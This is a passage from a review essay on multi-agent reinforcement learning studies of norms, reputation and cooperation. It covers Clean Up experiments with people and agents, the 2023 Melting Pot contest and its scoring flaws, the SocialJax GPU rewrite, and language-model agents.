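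Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice agents get at punishing. An agent eating at random breaks a single taboo about once every 24 berries, but with two taboos, it breaks one about once every 12. Other agents therefore get twice as many chances to learn how to punish, and they can use the same skill to enforce the useful rule.

Here the rules were built into the environment, and agents received a reward for enforcing them. The researchers said they were modeling how groups learn to enforce rules, not where rules come from. They compared the setup to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the law and private individuals enforced it. The reward is harder to defend as a model of everyday norms. Someone who scolds a guest for wearing the wrong color to a funeral usually gets no reward for it, and without one, an extra rule might only create extra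 work.

Agents may not need punishment to learn what the norms are. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred the rules by watching how others behaved. Newcomers picked up norms quickly from experienced agents, and groups converged on shared norms even when they started with none. But the agents complied with whatever norms they inferred, so the study doesn't explain why an agent would obey a norm.

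### Reputation in Clean Up, with people

None of the experiments above included people. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had both people and agents play Clean Up, which they made available through Lab2D. Charlie Beattie, the first author of the Lab2D paper, helped program the game. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented the same experiment again and interpreted it more cautiously.

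The researchers tested whether groups cooperate better when members can tell who is doing the work. They recruited 120 people, with an average age of 21.5, through the psychology department at University College London. Participants played in groups of five for 14 rounds of about two minutes each and earned half a penny per point. In seven rounds, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked alike and participants saw only their own bar. Half of the groups played the anonymous rounds first.

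The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides points from the game, each agent received a penalty based on its reputation:

penalty = α × max(c̄ − c, 0) + β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. A step spent cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps, so c mostly reflects roughly the last few dozen steps.

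In the table, a turn-taking score of 0 means one player made every trip to the river, and 1 means all five rotated perfectly. A territory score of 0 means players cleaned in the same places, and 1 means each had a separate area.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's points per round | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
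| Turn-taking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territory | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People and agents changed in the same direction on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. But being identifiable raised the agents' points by 78 percent and people's by only 25 percent, and people's turn-taking hardly changed. The claim in the 2025 paper that "anonymity destroys human cooperation" is too strong, because anonymous groups still earned 80 percent as much as identifiable ones.

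The totals for people and agents are not comparable, because the researchers adapted the game to human reaction times. People's rounds lasted 2,000 steps instead of the agents' 1,000, and their apples stopped growing only when pollution covered 60 percent of the river, compared with 32 percent for agents.

The human experiment gives direct evidence that this change to the display affects cooperation, at least among young adults playing for small sums. It is less clear that reputation was the cause. People reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 versus 1.8 on a seven-point scale). But the bars also showed when nobody was cleaning, which would help a group coordinate even if no one cared about reputation. A condition with bars but no identities could have separated the two explanations.

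The objection about design also applies to the agents, because the researchers wrote a motive to clean into their rewards. The formula nearly implies that these agents would clean more when they had better information about the others' cleaning. The two papers report identical results but describe the anonymous condition differently. McKee and colleagues write that agents had information only about players within nine squares, whereas according to the 2025 paper, the researchers added heavy noise to the information.

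Turn-taking is a more interesting match because it isn't part of the formula. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to learn than dividing up the river. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer, which gives the others a cue to go and clean. Players who wander at random almost never stay in five separate areas long enough to discover that dividing the river also works. Still, the formula probably helped turn-taking somewhat, because the penalty for falling behind discourages leaving the job to a fixed pair of cleaners.

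The match is also limited to outcomes. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, whereas the human groups did not improve significantly between their first and last rounds in either condition. People came to the laboratory already knowing how to take turns, and the agents' training doesn't show how people learned to do so.

The 2025 paper argues that earlier methods, such as the guilt-like penalty from 2018, would fail to reproduce the effect of anonymity because they depend on how much others earn and not on who those others are. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from how those methods work and did not run them in the two conditions. They do not claim that reputation is what sustains human cooperation in the game, or that only their model could fit the results. They acknowledge that their agents knew from the start that cleaning was the behavior that counted. To remove this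 assumption, they suggest letting agents learn norms from punishment, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, and letting groups with useless norms lose out to more successful ones.

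## From 2023 to 2026: a public contest, faster rewrites and language-model agents

The scores in both Melting Pot papers came from DeepMind's own agents. In 2023 the company and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, sponsored a contest that let anyone try to beat those scores. It was part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Melting Pot Contest*.

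### Four games and 51 new scenarios

Each team had to submit agents for four games. Clean Up has seven players, and Allelopathic Harvest has 16. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, and when two players meet, their tokens determine what each player earns. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim sections of wall and can permanently eliminate one another.

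In the first phase, teams could study 22 scenarios and the code of their bots. For the next ten days, they could still change their agents and received scores on 12 scenarios whose bots they could not inspect. In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three entries, and the organizers ran these for 80 episodes on each of 51 held-out scenarios. These included the 12 from the second phase, so teams had already received scores on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios.

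The organizers rescaled the returns so that a score above 1 meant beating the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0. Eight of the 23 teams did so.

The organizers misconfigured two of the held-out scenarios, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the suite's release notes. One Clean Up scenario used a "nice" version of the intended bot, and one Territory: Rooms scenario duplicated another. These mistakes affect too little of the test to change the overall conclusions.

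### A winner written by hand

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of submitting trained agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules.

In Territory: Rooms, the team's agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. If a neighbor does not perform the same sequence, they treat it as a stranger. The agents claim the walls around them, and from step 70 they break through into other areas. When they can reach a stranger, they try to shoot it during the delay before it can fire again.

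In Clean Up, the agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only harvest. A cleaner leaves for the orchard when it has seen no waste for 20 steps, or when it has recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It goes back to cleaning after three steps in the grass without seeing an apple. The agents therefore do some of the cleaning themselves but stop if strangers will do it.

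The rules for the other two games are simpler. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents eat the nearest ripe berry, or recolor plants red if none is ripe, and zap any green player that comes within range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they collect defection tokens and take cooperation tokens only when they see no defection tokens.

Several of the other leading teams did train their agents. One designed extra rewards for each game, and another used the rescaling method PopArt in all its networks. A team called rookie trained its agents on their summed rewards, but it too wanted them to tell one another from strangers. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular color, to identify themselves to one another. The team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered this on the last day, and did badly in that game.

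Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between their own group and the bots, and they had not planned for hand-written rules. They think that such rules worked well because people can easily understand these four games, and that harder games might have favored trained agents.

### What the contest score left out

The organizers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They measured social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards, including the bots'. But the contest ranked teams by focal per-capita return, which excludes the bots. Social welfare affected only the choice of scenarios. The organizers selected ones in which an agent could do well for itself and for the group, although it did not have to do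 both to score well.

Suppose two focal agents and one bot can earn 30 points in total from a territory. If they share it equally, each gets 10 and the contest score is 10. If the focal agents eliminate the bot and split its share, each gets 15, so the score rises by half while social welfare stays at 30. Trivedi and colleagues show a similar episode, in which two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the territory.

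They nevertheless state in their summary that "Melting Pot measures cooperative intelligence", because agents do well in it when they are good at cooperating with both familiar partners and strangers. Their own results make this hard to accept for the score they used. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. The average also concealed that the top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others, so their agents hardly meet a definition that requires success in a wide range of environments.

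Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that ranking teams game by game would have prevented such wins, and that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial play. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues had already suggested counting the bots' rewards. The contest is stronger evidence against the single score than against the scenarios, because the organizers could see the harm to the bots in the same episodes once they looked for it.

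### Inferring abilities from the scores

In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues tried to identify the abilities behind the results. All five also co-wrote the contest paper, so this is partly a critique of their own work.

The organizers had labeled every scenario with 16 demands, each either present or absent, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven and fitted a separate model to each entry. The model contains an ability θⱼ for each demand j, between 0 and 1, and a base chance ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

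Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario has demand j, and λⱼ = ρ if it does not

Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another. A statistical program then finds the values of θ and ρ that best fit the entry's scores, averaged over blocks of five episodes.

Take the winner's best entry, which has a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416, and an entry from another team with 0.811 and 0.820. The model then predicts these scores:

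| | Winner | Other entry |
|---|---|---|
| No demands | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.811⁷ = 0.23 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.416 × 0.837⁶ = 0.14 | 0.820 × 0.811⁶ = 0.23 |

The winner is ahead in scenarios with none of the seven demands but well behind in those that require reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues describe ρ as the probability of success when no demands are present, but under their formula that probability would be ρ⁷. Small differences in ρ therefore matter more than they seem to.

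The pattern extended beyond these two entries. Higher-scoring entries, including several that used learning, had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. They also allow that some leaders may have been more competent in general.

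The labels are a weak basis for anything more precise. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning also shared the same scenarios as each other, so an estimated ability at "teaching" might equally be an ability at punishing. Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates. They also removed every label that went with higher scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. This is a little circular, because they chose the labels using the same scores the labels were meant to explain. Some labels also apply to only a few scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. The winner's teaching ability, for example, could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.93.

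A bigger problem is that the model doesn't account for which game is being played. In an earlier analysis of eight entries, Trivedi and colleagues found that the winner was the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the reciprocity label applies mostly to that game, an entry that plays it badly for any reason will appear to lack reciprocity. The winner's written rules and the bots' low returns don't depend on the labels, and they are more direct evidence that a team could win without cooperating with strangers.

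### Thousands of copies at once

Few university groups can train agents on the scale DeepMind used. The contest organizers made training easier by shrinking each agent's picture from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, one pixel for each square of the grid, and found no significant difference in performance.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) went further in *SocialJax*. They rebuilt nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, in JAX, a Google programming library that can run Python-style code on graphics processors. Joel Leibo, the first author of the original Melting Pot paper, co-wrote the paper. The table gives total game steps per second, measured with agents acting at random on a machine with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and 14 ordinary processor cores.

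| | 1 original copy | 1 rewritten copy | 128 rewritten copies | 1,024 rewritten copies | 4,096 rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 430,000 | 610,000 |
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 1,400,000 | 3,400,000 |

A single rewritten copy is slower than the original, because a graphics processor gets its speed from applying the same operation to many numbers at once, and one small grid contains few numbers. With thousands of copies, the program can store all the maps together and update them in the same operations. When 4,096 copies of Clean Up run together, each advances by only about 150 steps per second, but they all advance at once. The benefit tapers off as copies are added, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 raises the total number of steps per second by only 42 percent.

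This suits reinforcement learning, which can use experience from many episodes at once, but it would not help a psychologist who wants five people to play one game.

Together, the 4,096 copies of Clean Up run about 226 times as fast as one original, but running only one original leaves most of the machine's CPU cores idle. If 14 originals ran side by side at full speed, they would total about 38,000 steps per second, and the rewrite would be about 16 times as fast.

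The gain in training time is larger. Guo and colleagues trained agents on Coins for a billion steps in about 3 hours. From the speed of shorter runs, they estimate that the original game would need about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 with Stable-Baselines3, two standard training libraries. The ninefold difference between the libraries on the same game shows how much training time depends on the training code rather than the simulator. Guo and colleagues could not compare their system with the code behind DeepMind's published scores because DeepMind has not released it.

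The 610,000 steps per second is also not directly comparable to the 250,000 frames per second that Lab2D's developers reported in 2020. The 2020 figure was for a simple two-player world. Clean Up has seven players and more complicated rules, and the rewritten version, unlike Lab2D, draws no pictures for its agents. The original Coins, which also has two players, ran at a twentieth of the 2020 speed. Melting Pot's extra layer of components may explain part of that gap, but the hardware and the rules of the game also differed.

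The rewrite also changes the task. An agent in SocialJax receives an 11-by-11 grid of codes, each standing for a kind of object, so it does not have to learn what an apple looks like. The maps also differ, so scores from the two systems are not comparable. More importantly, Guo and colleagues describe no background populations. Their agents play with the partners they trained with, the limitation Melting Pot was designed to overcome.

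### How much selfishness to keep

Cheaper training makes it practical to try many settings of the same game. In one set of experiments, Guo and colleagues had agents exchange part of their rewards. With n players, an agent that keeps a share s of its own reward learns from

U = s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other players' rewards)

The table shows the returns for different weights that an agent puts on each of the other players' rewards, relative to its own. At 0 the agents are purely selfish, and at 1 they value everyone's reward equally. Both games have seven players, so at 0.5 an agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the others.

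| Relative weight of another player's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |

In Commons Harvest: Open, agents did best when they shared all their rewards. In Clean Up, they did best with partial sharing, but results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation at 0.5 was 340). Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone receives the same reward, an agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and can also do well by letting others work.

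The last column corresponds to the prosocial variants in the Melting Pot papers, so those papers may have understated what agents with mixed motives could achieve in Clean Up. Melting Pot's scenarios could test whether such agents would also cope better with free-riding strangers, but SocialJax has no equivalent.

### Language models and the state of the code

Some researchers have replaced the trained policy with a large language model. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), Cross, Xiang and colleagues built an agent that adapts during an episode by generating guesses about the other players' strategies and favoring those that correctly predict what the players do next. It did better than earlier language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents in a range of Melting Pot games.

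The contest organizers also turned to language-model agents, but without the grid. Trivedi and colleagues announced that their next contest, in 2024, would use Concordia, a text-based system in which agents describe what they want to do and a "game master", usually also run by a language model, decides what happens. Agents can negotiate and make promises, which is very awkward to do by walking around and firing beams. However, researchers give up some control. In Clean Up, they know the exact probability that an apple will grow, and no language model has to judge whether it did.

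Melting Pot still runs on Lab2D, and Leibo and colleagues wrote in Melting Pot's documentation that they planned to maintain and extend the suite. Melting Pot 2.4.0, which corrected the two faulty contest scenarios, came out in December 2024 and was still the latest version in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Google DeepMind added no code to Lab2D's public repository between October 2023 and at least May 2025. In September 2026, it published installation files for Lab2D 1.0.2, which support Python 3.11 to 3.14 on Linux and macOS.
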